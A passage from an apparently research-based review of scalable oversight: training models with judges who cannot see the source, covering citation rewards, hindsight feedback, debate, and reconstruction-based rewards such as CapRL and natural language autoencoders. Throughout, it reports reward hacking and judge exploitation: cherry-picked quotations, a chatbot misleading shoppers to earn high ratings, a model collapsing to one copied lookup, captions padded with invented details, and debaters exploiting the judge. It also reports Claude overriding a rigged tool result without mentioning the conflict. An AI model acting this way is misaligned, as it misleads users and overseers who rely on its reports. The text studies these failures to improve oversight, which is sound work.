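When the budget is very small, buying only cheap labels works best, because the model can't learn the task from a handful of accurate ones. With a large budget, accurate labels alone work best. In between, a mix works best, because the model learns roughly what to do from the cheap labels and the accurate ones correct it. With a budget of $257, accuracy rose from 77% to 79% when the researchers used the accurate labels on the questions the model was least certain about after training on the cheap ones. Developers might choose what to audit in the same way, although they would have to pause training while people produced the labels.

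Larger models also needed fewer examples. In a separate test on multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with so few accurate labels that buying cheaper, less accurate ones wasn't worthwhile. Mallen and Belrose think that such models mostly contain the knowledge already and only need training to report it.

Training captions with a judge who can't see the photographs differs from the experiment in two ways. First, the small model made mistakes because it was a weak reader, but a judge who can't see the photographs may consistently favour the same kind of invented detail, and more cheap labels would reinforce that preference. Second, the larger model only chose between answers, while a model that writes captions can search for whatever the judge likes. Mallen and Belrose note that tasks with many possible outputs may bring further problems.

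### Making the policy show its evidence

Developers can have the policy bring parts of the source to the judge instead of sending the judge to the source. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and save quotations from pages, and it then wrote an answer from those quotations. People compared pairs of answers, using each answer's quotations to judge whether its claims were accurate, without having to research the question themselves.

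The researchers collected about 21,500 comparisons and trained a reward model that also received the quotations. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and used the reward model to choose one. People preferred its answers to those written by humans using the same browser 56% of the time. They preferred its answers to the most popular ones on Reddit 69% of the time, although the researchers removed the quotations for this comparison.

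In the writing stage, the policy and the judge see the same evidence, so a careful judge can notice if the answer adds a statistic that isn't in any of the quotations. In the browsing stage, however, the policy sees whole pages and chooses which parts the judge will see. It can support a weak claim by saving the one paragraph that favours it and omitting those that don't.

Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure "incentivizes models to cherry-pick references" that labellers will find convincing, even if these don't fairly represent the evidence. They saw early signs of this in the system's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. When asked whether dreaming of doing something and making a wish leads to success, it answered that thought can make a wish come true. Even when they checked answers against the quotations, labellers had trouble spotting subtle paraphrasing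 errors. The researchers also warn that citations make answers look more authoritative, so readers may be more likely to believe the remaining errors.

### Quotations that a program can verify

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a similar system built at DeepMind. Each answer came with one quotation, and the software let the model quote only text that was in the document. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply, and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that everything in the answer was true. They also said which of two answers they preferred. The reward model received the quotation but not the rest of the document, so that it would have the same information as the raters.

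This partial view improved the answers considerably. On short factual questions, a model trained only on good examples gave a plausible and supported first answer 50% of the time. When the reward model picked the best of 64 attempts, the figure was 80%. On questions that needed an explanation, the best system reached 67%. The researchers also let the system reply "I don't know" when the reward model's score was too low. When it declined about 30% of the questions, its results on the rest rose to about 90% for short factual questions and 80% for those that needed an explanation.

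Each of these figures comes from only about 120 questions and measures whether the quotation supports the answer, not whether the answer is true. The researchers showed the difference with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. When other raters compared the same answers with known correct and incorrect ones, they judged only 22.2% both true and informative.

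GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings and quoted a page that gives this as the company's slogan. Few pages state that the drink doesn't make people grow wings, so the correct answer is harder to support with a quotation than the false one. Requiring quotations can therefore train a policy to prefer a false answer when the true one is so obvious that people rarely write it down.

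Some true statements also can't be proved with a short quotation. Proving that no US president was ever an AI researcher, for example, would require evidence about every president. The same problem arises when a summary reports that a contract contains no penalty clause. A judge who marks down every unsupported claim would discourage the policy from mentioning absences, even when the reader needs to know about them.

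Menick and colleagues also recognise that a genuine quotation can mislead. An answer might quote a study without mentioning that several others failed to reproduce its result. Counting missing quotations against the policy, as economists who study disclosure recommend, doesn't solve this, because the judge doesn't know which passages are missing. Both teams suggest having a second model look for opposing evidence, as in a debate.

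### Rewarding citations automatically

More recent systems use language models to check citations during training. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model to write research reports. Software splits each report into claims and finds the extracts that each claim cites. A second language model acts as the judge, giving 1 point if the extracts fully support the claim, half a point for partial support and none otherwise. It separately scores whether the extracts are relevant. If a claim has no citation, the judge considers whether it needed one. The reward also includes the share of citations that lead to an extract the model being trained had retrieved.

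*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar reward, with a weight of 0.6 on the content of the citations and 0.4 on their format. A report whose citations had perfect format but supported nothing could still earn 0.4. The instructions to its judge are also lenient. A claim counts as fully supported if the extract supports "most information" in it, and as partly supported even if a small part contradicts the extract. An invented percentage in an otherwise accurate sentence might therefore reduce the reward only slightly or not at all.

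The judge in that prompt sees the question, the claim and the cited extract, but not the rest of the document. It can catch a claim that goes beyond the extract, but it can't tell when the extract stops just before a sentence that adds an important qualification.

Some evidence suggests that these rewards improve citations. *MCite-RL* (2026) compared training with and without a citation reward for a model that answers questions using retrieved material in more than one medium. Without the reward, citations became slightly more precise as the answers improved, but the gain soon levelled off, especially on kinds of data the model hadn't trained on. With the reward, precision was higher on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

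Accurate answers don't show that a model used its evidence. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the text that search agents had retrieved and the reasoning the agents wrote next, and asked it whether the reasoning used the text properly. Two versions of an agent called Search-R1 had similar accuracy on one set of questions, 48.0% and 48.8%, but the first version's reasoning passed this check 69% of the time and the second's only 24%.

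Xu and colleagues then added such checks to the reward, along with a check that the reasoning supported the final answer. Their agent improved on a similar Search-R1 agent by around 14% in its use of retrieved text and around 7.7% in support for the answer, and it was also more accurate. However, as with the agents that fetched pages and ignored them, agreement between the evidence, reasoning and answer doesn't prove that one led to the next.

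### A rule that rewarded repetition

Rules that don't need a judge can go wrong more dramatically. In *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by looking up facts in a database. Part of the reward was the share of lookups that returned text that the model then repeated word for word in its answer. The rule was meant to reward answers that used the retrieved facts, and it needed no answer key.

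Over the first 250 training steps, the share of questions the model answered correctly with a name it had retrieved rose from 3.8% to 9.6%. Within the next 50 steps, that share fell to zero, and the share of all answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 39.5% to zero. The same collapse occurred in all four runs. The model had learned to make one lookup, repeat something from the result and stop.

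The formula rewards this strategy. A model that needs three lookups to reach an answer and names only the last result scores one-third on this part of the reward, while one that makes a single lookup and copies the result scores 1, even if the result doesn't answer the question. Word-for-word matching can show that a quotation is genuine, but someone still has to judge whether it is relevant.

### Feedback after the consequences

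A judge may also learn about the source from what happens later. If an app tells a blind person that a carton contains milk but it contains orange juice, they will find out when they pour it. If they give feedback then, they can penalise the false description even though they never saw the carton.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this in a simulated shop like the one in *Machine Bullshit*. The shopper needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses between three options, but only the chatbot can see the full table of features and prices. In ordinary RLHF, the shopper compares two chatbots' service immediately after the conversations. In *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, the shopper compares them only after making a choice and learning its simulated outcome, such as whether the television they bought has 8K resolution.

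The researchers trained small Llama models as chatbots, and a larger Llama model played the shoppers and simulated the outcomes. They measured the real benefit to the shopper on a scale from −1 to 1. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

In one comparison, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback received almost perfect ratings, but shoppers' average benefit was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. The chatbot trained with hindsight received lower ratings, but shoppers' average benefit was 0.18. When the researchers used the smaller chatbot model to simulate the outcomes instead, the benefit was still 0.12.

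They then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people, who each chatted with one of them by selecting questions and reading prepared answers.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

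Ratings after the conversation hardly differed between the chatbots, so they did not show which one was misleading people. A clear difference appeared only when buyers learned what they had bought. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and nobody spent their own money.

The benefit may extend beyond shopping. The researchers trained the models only on the shop, but on one set of hallucination tests, average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

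Liang and colleagues explain the improvement by noting that a persuasive chatbot can change what shoppers expect but not what the simulated television can do. Even a simulator that makes mistakes gives the chatbot no reason to lie, as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. However, the simulator can expose a false claim about the actual source only if it has some information about that source. Without that information, the judge again rewards descriptions of what is usual.

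### When the truth doesn't come out

A shopper who buys a product learns about that product but not about the others. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that the $950 model was the only one that met the requirement. The customer bought it and would have found that the racks adjusted as promised, but would not have learned about the $770 model from the purchase.

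This chatbot was trained with *partial hindsight*, in which the shopper learns only about their own purchase. The researchers also tried *oracle hindsight*, which gives the shopper the full information. That can expose the omission, but someone must again supply the whole table.

People who don't act may learn nothing further. In the study with real participants, those who bought nothing received no further information before giving their second rating. A chatbot that wrongly told someone no television met their needs could therefore go uncorrected, as could the booking assistant that talked a traveller out of a trip. The same problem affects claims about how an agent did its work, such as a claim that it valued a company independently.

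Delayed feedback works like an audit whose rate depends on how often people discover the truth. With the same g of 0.5 and L of 2, it deters a false claim only if people discover it more than 20% of the time. People will probably discover half of the false claims about what is in a carton, so training would strongly discourage such claims. If people discover only 5% of false claims that a cupboard is empty, because few of them go and look, each one still gains an average of 0.375 points. With β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of such a claim by about 43. A policy trained this way could become more accurate about cartons while making more false claims that cupboards are empty.

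## Can two opposed models inform a judge who has not read the text?

A model that quotes its source chooses which passages the judge sees. *Debate* adds a second model that has seen the same source and argues for a different answer. The judge sees only their exchange and picks a winner, so one model gains exactly what the other loses. If the first model quotes the one paragraph that favours its claim, the second can win by quoting the next paragraph, which undermines it.

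The proposal comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, and rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Consider an agent that reports ten errors in its 4,096-line log, which actually contains 13. The opponent asks for the number in each half. The agent's two figures have to add up to ten, so at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent picks that half. They split it again and carry on until, after 12 rounds, a single line is left for the judge to read. A truthful agent survives this treatment, because every half has as many errors as it said. (Irving and colleagues make the same argument about counting prime numbers.)

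The judge does have to see that last line. Irving and colleagues stress that debate works only if the debaters can't fake what they reveal, since nobody can usefully debate a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. If two models argued about the colour of a blind person's mug, that person would have only their conflicting claims to go on.

### A few pixels of a digit

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, and one named the correct digit while the other named a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small image classifier trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. The judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better.

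| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | True digit wins the debate | True digit wins if the liar needn't commit to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The last column is the fairer comparison with random pixels, because there the judge chose among all ten digits, as it did without a debate. The gain is smaller but still clear. Lying is much harder after committing to a specific lie, because the liar can't adapt the story to whatever the opponent reveals.

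A dishonest player could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, probably because the programs could reveal only ink. An honest player could not show the blank space where an 8 would have had a line. Similarly, quoting from a contract cannot prove that it contains no penalty clause.

### Stories the judge hasn't read

Most later experiments used the QuALITY stories that Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators, and had one debater defend the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one.

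The first results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had writers argue for each answer and attach up to three short extracts. Judges could also read the story for 90 seconds. The extracts improved judges' accuracy, but adding the arguments did not. On about half the questions, for example, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with extracts added, and 71.7% with extracts and arguments.

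In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same team then added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes. Judges who read both rounds of arguments were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for those who had only the extracts and the story, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) withheld the story from the judges, who saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted. The debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

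Judges did better with human debaters than with human advisers, but they did no better with GPT-4 debaters than with a GPT-4 adviser. One reason is that GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers. With GPT-4 as the adviser, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. When human advisers defended the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

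In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better debates from AI models by having GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and using a model to select the most persuasive. Verdicts from this experiment later helped to train Wen and colleagues' task-specific reward model.

| Study | Debaters and advisers | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Question only |
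|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | – |
| Same study | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Same study | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about three-fifths of the gap between knowing only the question and having the full text.

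These results are compatible with the earlier negative ones because the researchers made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has extracts and some time with the story. The later studies tested whether two opposed advisers are better than one for a judge who has no access to the story.

### The opponent or the quotations?

In Khan and colleagues' debates, a program checks every quotation and marks it as verified if the exact words appear in the story, and as unverified otherwise. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this program, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

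They tested how much the quotations mattered by removing them. AI judges became less accurate when they saw arguments without quotations. They were most accurate when they saw quotations without arguments, which suggests that the arguments mainly helped the debater with the wrong answer. Of 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they mostly relied on the quotations.

But single advisers could also quote the story, and judges still did worse with them than with debaters. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human advisers quoted more than the two debaters combined, with 402 characters of new quotation per round compared with 362. Over a whole session, advisers revealed 5.8% of the story on average, and debaters revealed 3.5%. In 52% of the cases where judges of human advisers reached the wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of the adviser, which an opponent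 who had read the story could have quoted.

An opponent can also rebut the other side's argument. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated the effect of rebuttal from the benefit of hearing both sides. In their "double consultancy", the judge reads a case for each answer, but neither adviser has seen the other's. On hard questions, AI judges were right 56.7% of the time with one adviser, 62.0% with two separate advisers and 65.7% with a debate. More than half of the improvement therefore came without rebuttal. Rebuttal may not explain all of the rest, because the researchers trained the debaters and the advisers differently.

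Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges did no better after three rounds than after the first, before either debater had replied to the other. Most of the benefit seems to come from having two sides with opposite interests choose the quotations, while the tool stops them from inventing any, so the method depends on how well the honest side chooses. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong in their study, the debater with the right answer had used evidence poorly. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

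### An adviser who chooses what to argue

Consultancy is easy to beat because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time by design. A captioning model or a summariser that has seen its source should usually be right more often. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore also tested *open consultancy*, in which the adviser argues for the answer it would have given anyway.

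Their study covered nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater and adviser and four AI models as judges. Three of the tasks hid an article from the judge. On these tasks, when the debaters and adviser were assigned answers to argue for, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. They were also more accurate with debate than when guessing unaided, except for the weakest judge, the small model Gemma 7B. Every judge did better still when it could read the article.

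When the adviser could choose its answer, it chose the right one 88% of the time on the hidden-article tasks. Judges were then more accurate with the adviser than in an equivalent debate, where one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. But they found the adviser about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate, they were somewhat less likely to accept right answers than with the adviser, and much less likely to accept wrong ones.

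For training, the second pattern can be more useful even if the judge is less accurate overall. A judge who always agrees with an adviser who is right 88% of the time is also right 88% of the time, but gives true and false answers the same reward, so training does not favour the true ones. A judge who accepts 90% of the same adviser's right answers and half of the wrong ones is right only about 85% of the time, but rewards true answers far more often than false ones.

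### When the judge can see everything

In Kenton and colleagues' other tasks, the judge saw the same question as the debaters, and the same image if there was one, but was usually a weaker model. Debate still beat consultancy, but it had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, in this setting, debate improves the judge's rewards only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rebuttals added nothing there either. A critic who has read a text that the judge hasn't will usually meet that condition, which may be why debate does best when the text is hidden.

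*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also tested a gap in capability rather than in access to the text. Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Human judges chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

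The improvement is real but modest. By design, about half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic, and guessing at random would have raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50%. The debate and consultancy groups also started about ten points apart.

Results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. When the researchers didn't give the models a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. These models may have already known many of the answers, so the results are weak evidence of how well they would judge a debate about a private document.

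### Training on the verdicts

A judge that is accurate on existing debates may still give poor training feedback, because a model may learn to win in ways that make the judge less accurate. Arnesen and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3 8B to debate QuALITY stories against copies of itself, rewarding it according to how confident the judge was in its side. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, and it couldn't read the stories. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, although their reward never used the correct answers. Training a single adviser to persuade the same judge produced no such improvement.

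This result is encouraging for the judge, but it doesn't show that the trained model would describe a story truthfully by itself. The researchers assigned the answers, so the model also learned to defend wrong ones. In Irving and colleagues' original proposal, both debaters choose their answers and may agree, so honesty can become the winning strategy.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, improved the debaters' prompts without changing the models' weights. They started with 35 prompts in seven styles, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. In each of 20 generations, they discarded the weaker half and had a language model write variations on the rest. In one version, they selected prompts that persuaded a judge who hadn't read the story. In another, they selected pairs of prompts that led the judge to the right answer.

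Selecting for persuasion produced test accuracy at least as high, and the gap between training and test accuracy was up to 13.94% smaller. In one run, prompts that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts on new questions, with a correlation of 0.892. But that run used only ten questions, and the prompts included a group the researchers had bred to be inept, which probably strengthened the correlation. In another run, the deceptive style overtook the rational one in the last two generations.

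Other training experiments have used problem-solving tasks instead of hidden stories. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) has one model propose a solution, a second criticise it and the first reply. It found that models trained this way exploited the judge's weaknesses less than models trained in the ordinary way on an AI judge's scores, and that extra turns helped more when the judge was weaker. Carro and colleagues also describe 2026 work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge.

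A new version of the pixel experiment suggests what the opponent contributes during training. In *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a LessWrong forum post, agents show a judge four of an image's 36 patches. The post compares debate with a single agent that names the kind of object the judge will find most convincing and chooses all four patches.

Against a fixed judge, the single agent named the true kind less often as it searched harder for convincing patches. Its accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points across six sets of images, while accuracy under debate stayed roughly level. But debate was never more than about 3 points more accurate than averaging the judge's verdicts over every possible choice of four patches. The opponent seems to have prevented exploitation of the judge without giving the judge much more information.

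The author then let the judge keep learning from the patches the agents chose. On handwritten digits, when the judge also saw the agent's answer, the single agent now reached 94.4% and the best form of debate reached 94.1%. The judge had learned to penalise false claims without help from an opponent. However, it learned this from the correct label for every image, and a judge who hasn't seen the source doesn't have such labels.

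## Can a description be scored by what can be recovered from it?

In a debate, a judge who hasn't seen the source has to decide who is right. Developers can avoid relying on such a judgment by giving the description to a *reader*, a model without access to the source, and rewarding the policy according to how well the reader can answer questions about the source or reconstruct it.

The reader can't see the photograph, like the judge in the bus example. But the reward depends on the photograph, because developers compare the reader's answers with the correct ones. A caption that mentions a red bus earns credit only if it helps the reader answer questions about that photograph correctly.

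### Testing the reader

In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a small captioning model this way. A large multimodal model wrote multiple-choice questions about each image. A smaller one then tried each question with and without the image, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right with the image and wrong without it. This left about 75,000 images. The filter matters because models can answer many questions about images without seeing them.

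During training, the policy wrote several captions for each image. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters answered the questions using only the caption, and the reward was the share it got right. The researchers shuffled the answer options each time because the text-only model tended to favour certain positions.

Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen with a blue mug on the counter and a smoking pan on the stove. A reader who sees only a caption answers questions about the colour of the mug, what is on the stove and how many windows there are, with four options each. If the caption doesn't help with a question, the reader guesses and is right a quarter of the time.

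| Caption | Average reward |
|---|---|
| A kitchen | 0.25 |
| A kitchen with a blue mug | 0.50 |
| A kitchen with a blue mug and a smoking pan | 0.75 |
| A kitchen with a red mug and a smoking pan | 0.42 |
| A kitchen with a blue mug, a smoking pan and a bowl of lemons | 0.75 |

The caption that mentions the pan gets a higher reward, which would not happen if we only checked the claims in each caption. Getting the mug's colour wrong lowers the reward. With β at 0.1, training would reduce the odds of the red-mug caption relative to the correct one by a factor of about 28.

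This reward encourages guessing, as do the benchmarks that give no credit for admitting ignorance, but it doesn't require false confidence. "Possibly blue" should get about the same reward as "blue", because the reader has to pick an option and will probably still pick blue.

Training made the captions more informative. When a text-only model used them to answer 11 sets of questions, its average accuracy rose from 39.9% to 48.3%, matching its accuracy with captions from a model with 24 times as many parameters. Training on direct ratings from two multimodal models worked less well. One rated short captions higher, and the captioning model ended up writing only ":description". The other rated long captions higher, and the captioning model added irrelevant text.

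One question per image gave most of the benefit. In a smaller comparison, average accuracy was 40.6% before training, 48.0% with one question per image and 48.5% with three. The policy writes the caption before it sees the question, so the caption has to cover whatever a question might ask about.

These tests have the same form as the training reward, so they miss the same errors. Xing and colleagues also used the captions to train other multimodal models. Training on CapRL's captions led to an average score of 59.9 across 12 benchmarks, compared with 57.1 for an existing set of captions of the same images. This is further evidence that the captions are informative, but it doesn't show how many of their details are false.

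### When nobody asks about the lemons

The last caption in the table includes an invented bowl of lemons and loses no points for it. So if the starting policy tended to add the lemons, training does nothing to remove them.

More questions would help only a little, because whoever writes them is looking at the photograph. They might ask about the mug or the pan, but they have no reason to ask about lemons that aren't there. The policy is therefore less likely to be penalized for inventing an object than for making a mistake about a real one.

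The reward can even encourage the policy to invent details. Suppose the policy can't make out an object in a dark corner and assigns a 10% chance to its being a toaster. Mentioning a toaster will raise the reward if there is one and a question is about it, and probably won't lower the reward if there isn't. The policy can therefore gain by listing many such guesses.

*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to video and added a length penalty. Captions of up to 2,048 tokens receive the full length reward, which falls to zero at 3,072. Without this penalty, captions kept growing during training until the system was cutting off more than 30% of them. The penalty limits how much the policy can add to a caption, but it doesn't depend on whether the additions are true.

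The researchers also measured coverage and accuracy separately. In the table, accuracy means factuality for images, while for videos it means the share of a caption's content that matches a reference description.

| Test | Coverage before and after training | Accuracy before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 59.3 → 73.7 | 79.3 → 80.5 |
| Videos, Dream-1K | 33.4 → 45.4 | 89.4 → 82.3 |
| Videos, actions in CaReBench | 23.9 → 40.6 | 81.5 → 70.5 |
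| Videos, objects in CaReBench | 29.9 → 54.8 | 80.3 → 70.6 |

Coverage rose sharply on every test, while accuracy barely improved for images and fell for videos. Yang and colleagues attribute the fall partly to true details that the references omit, but acknowledge that longer captions also introduce small errors and occasional hallucinations. They had already used more detailed references and relaxed the matching for plausible details, so omissions from the references may not explain the whole fall.

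The policy also learned to report the kind of information the questions covered. Some of the video questions were about timing, such as when a man first opens a blue door. On a test of locating events in time, average accuracy using the captions rose from 10.4 to 21.4, higher than that of a general-purpose model almost 60 times the size.

Developers could add questions about things that a caption mentions but the photograph lacks. But to write them, they would have to compare the caption with the photograph, and they could then mark the false claims without the questions.

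### Describing something nobody can read

Asking the reader to reconstruct the source might seem to solve this problem, because the whole source then counts towards the score. It also doesn't need an answer key written by someone who understands the source. This makes it attractive for scoring descriptions of a language model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that represent its internal state as it processes text, because people can't read them directly.

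At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models to do this. Both start as copies of the model under study. The writer receives an activation h and produces a short text z. The reader receives only z and produces its own estimate of the activation, ĥ(z). Training tries to minimise

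L = the average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the real activation and the estimate. The reader learns directly from its errors, while the writer learns by reinforcement learning, with −‖h − ĥ(z)‖² as its reward. To make the results easier to interpret, the researchers report the *fraction of variance explained*,

1 − L/V,

where V is the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than that guess, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

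This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Without preparation, the writer produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the original text and guessed what a model might be attending to. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, while the usual penalty for drift kept the writer close to ordinary English.

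The explanations helped the researchers find real problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the team to suspect, and then find, training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

In another test, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then used its own figure. A separate technique for tracing the model's computations supported this. An agent's final message can leave out this kind of information.

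Changing an explanation could also change what the model did. Claude was writing a couplet that would normally end with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in the explanation with a mouse, used the reader to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activation. The new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so the explanation had captured something that affected the model's choice.

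### What the inventors found about invented details

The explanations also included many false statements. For example, when the model was processing text about Korean historical records, an explanation named a source the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

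Researchers tested whether the reader could separate true claims from false ones by deleting one claim at a time and measuring the effect on the reconstruction. Deleting a true claim made the reconstruction worse, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to check any particular claim. Deleting a false claim related to the text also did more harm than deleting an unrelated false claim, so false claims on the right topic helped the reader.

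The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training, although there had been reason to think it might fall. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the flat rate as a sign that the reward probably doesn't directly encourage fabrication. They recommend reading explanations for themes and confirming important findings by other methods.

These checks cover only claims about the text, which people can read, and there is no such text for claims about what the model thinks. For example, mentions of being tested were more common in explanations when Claude was in an evaluation than in ordinary use, and less common when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that this pattern doesn't establish that Claude believed it was being tested. An internal state that merely registered artificial-looking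 prompts would produce the same pattern.

### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

Šekrst and Geld argue more broadly that successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not that the text describes it correctly. Someone might direct you to "the house with the green door" when the door is blue. If no other house on the street has a coloured door, you will still find the right one.

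Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this difference on a released autoencoder for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. The reader converted competing explanations back into activations, and Denamganaï checked which came closer to the real activation. The original explanation came closer in all 320 comparisons with explanations from other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with a copy of itself that had one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright".

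The second result comes from 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it isn't clearly different from the 50% expected by chance. The test favours the method in one way, because it compares each explanation with the real activation, which a person reading the explanation can't do. But it also assumes that the original explanation was true. If a claim was already false before Denamganaï changed it, the reader had no true version to prefer, which would push the result towards 50%.

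That is a serious concern for this autoencoder. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare explanations with the text that produced the activations. In the released version for Qwen2.5-7B, the text contradicted or failed to support 92.6% of the claims. The figures for three other released versions were between 76% and 83%. Some unsupported claims might correctly describe what the model expected to come next, so the share of false claims may be lower.

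Another language model used the same explanations to identify how the text continued, choosing correctly from ten options at least 96% of the time. In one example, the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the explanation lists Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but a reader can still infer from them that the passage is about someone's real name.

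Lek and colleagues also trained new autoencoders for three open models and followed them over time. The autoencoders' explanations became better at distinguishing similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". But as reconstruction improved, a combined measure of unsupported claims and bad writing rose too, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, found that the rate of false claims stayed flat with Claude. The two studies used different models and measures, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

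An experiment that Lek and colleagues cite shows that reconstruction depends little on whether a description is true. Researchers prepared an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B with summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. After joint training, this autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one prepared normally, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible given the text. The normal version's share of plausible statements also fell during joint training, from 21% to 7.6%.

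The false summaries contained some true information. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and earlier work had found that the part of an explanation about the last token mattered most for reconstruction. The false statements may also have varied with the subject of the text in ways the reader could learn.

### When the reader learns the writer's code

Suppose half the mugs in a set of photographs are blue and half are red. One policy always reports the right colour, and another always reports the wrong one. A reader trained with the second policy can learn that "red" means blue and then identify every mug's colour correctly, so both policies get a perfect score.

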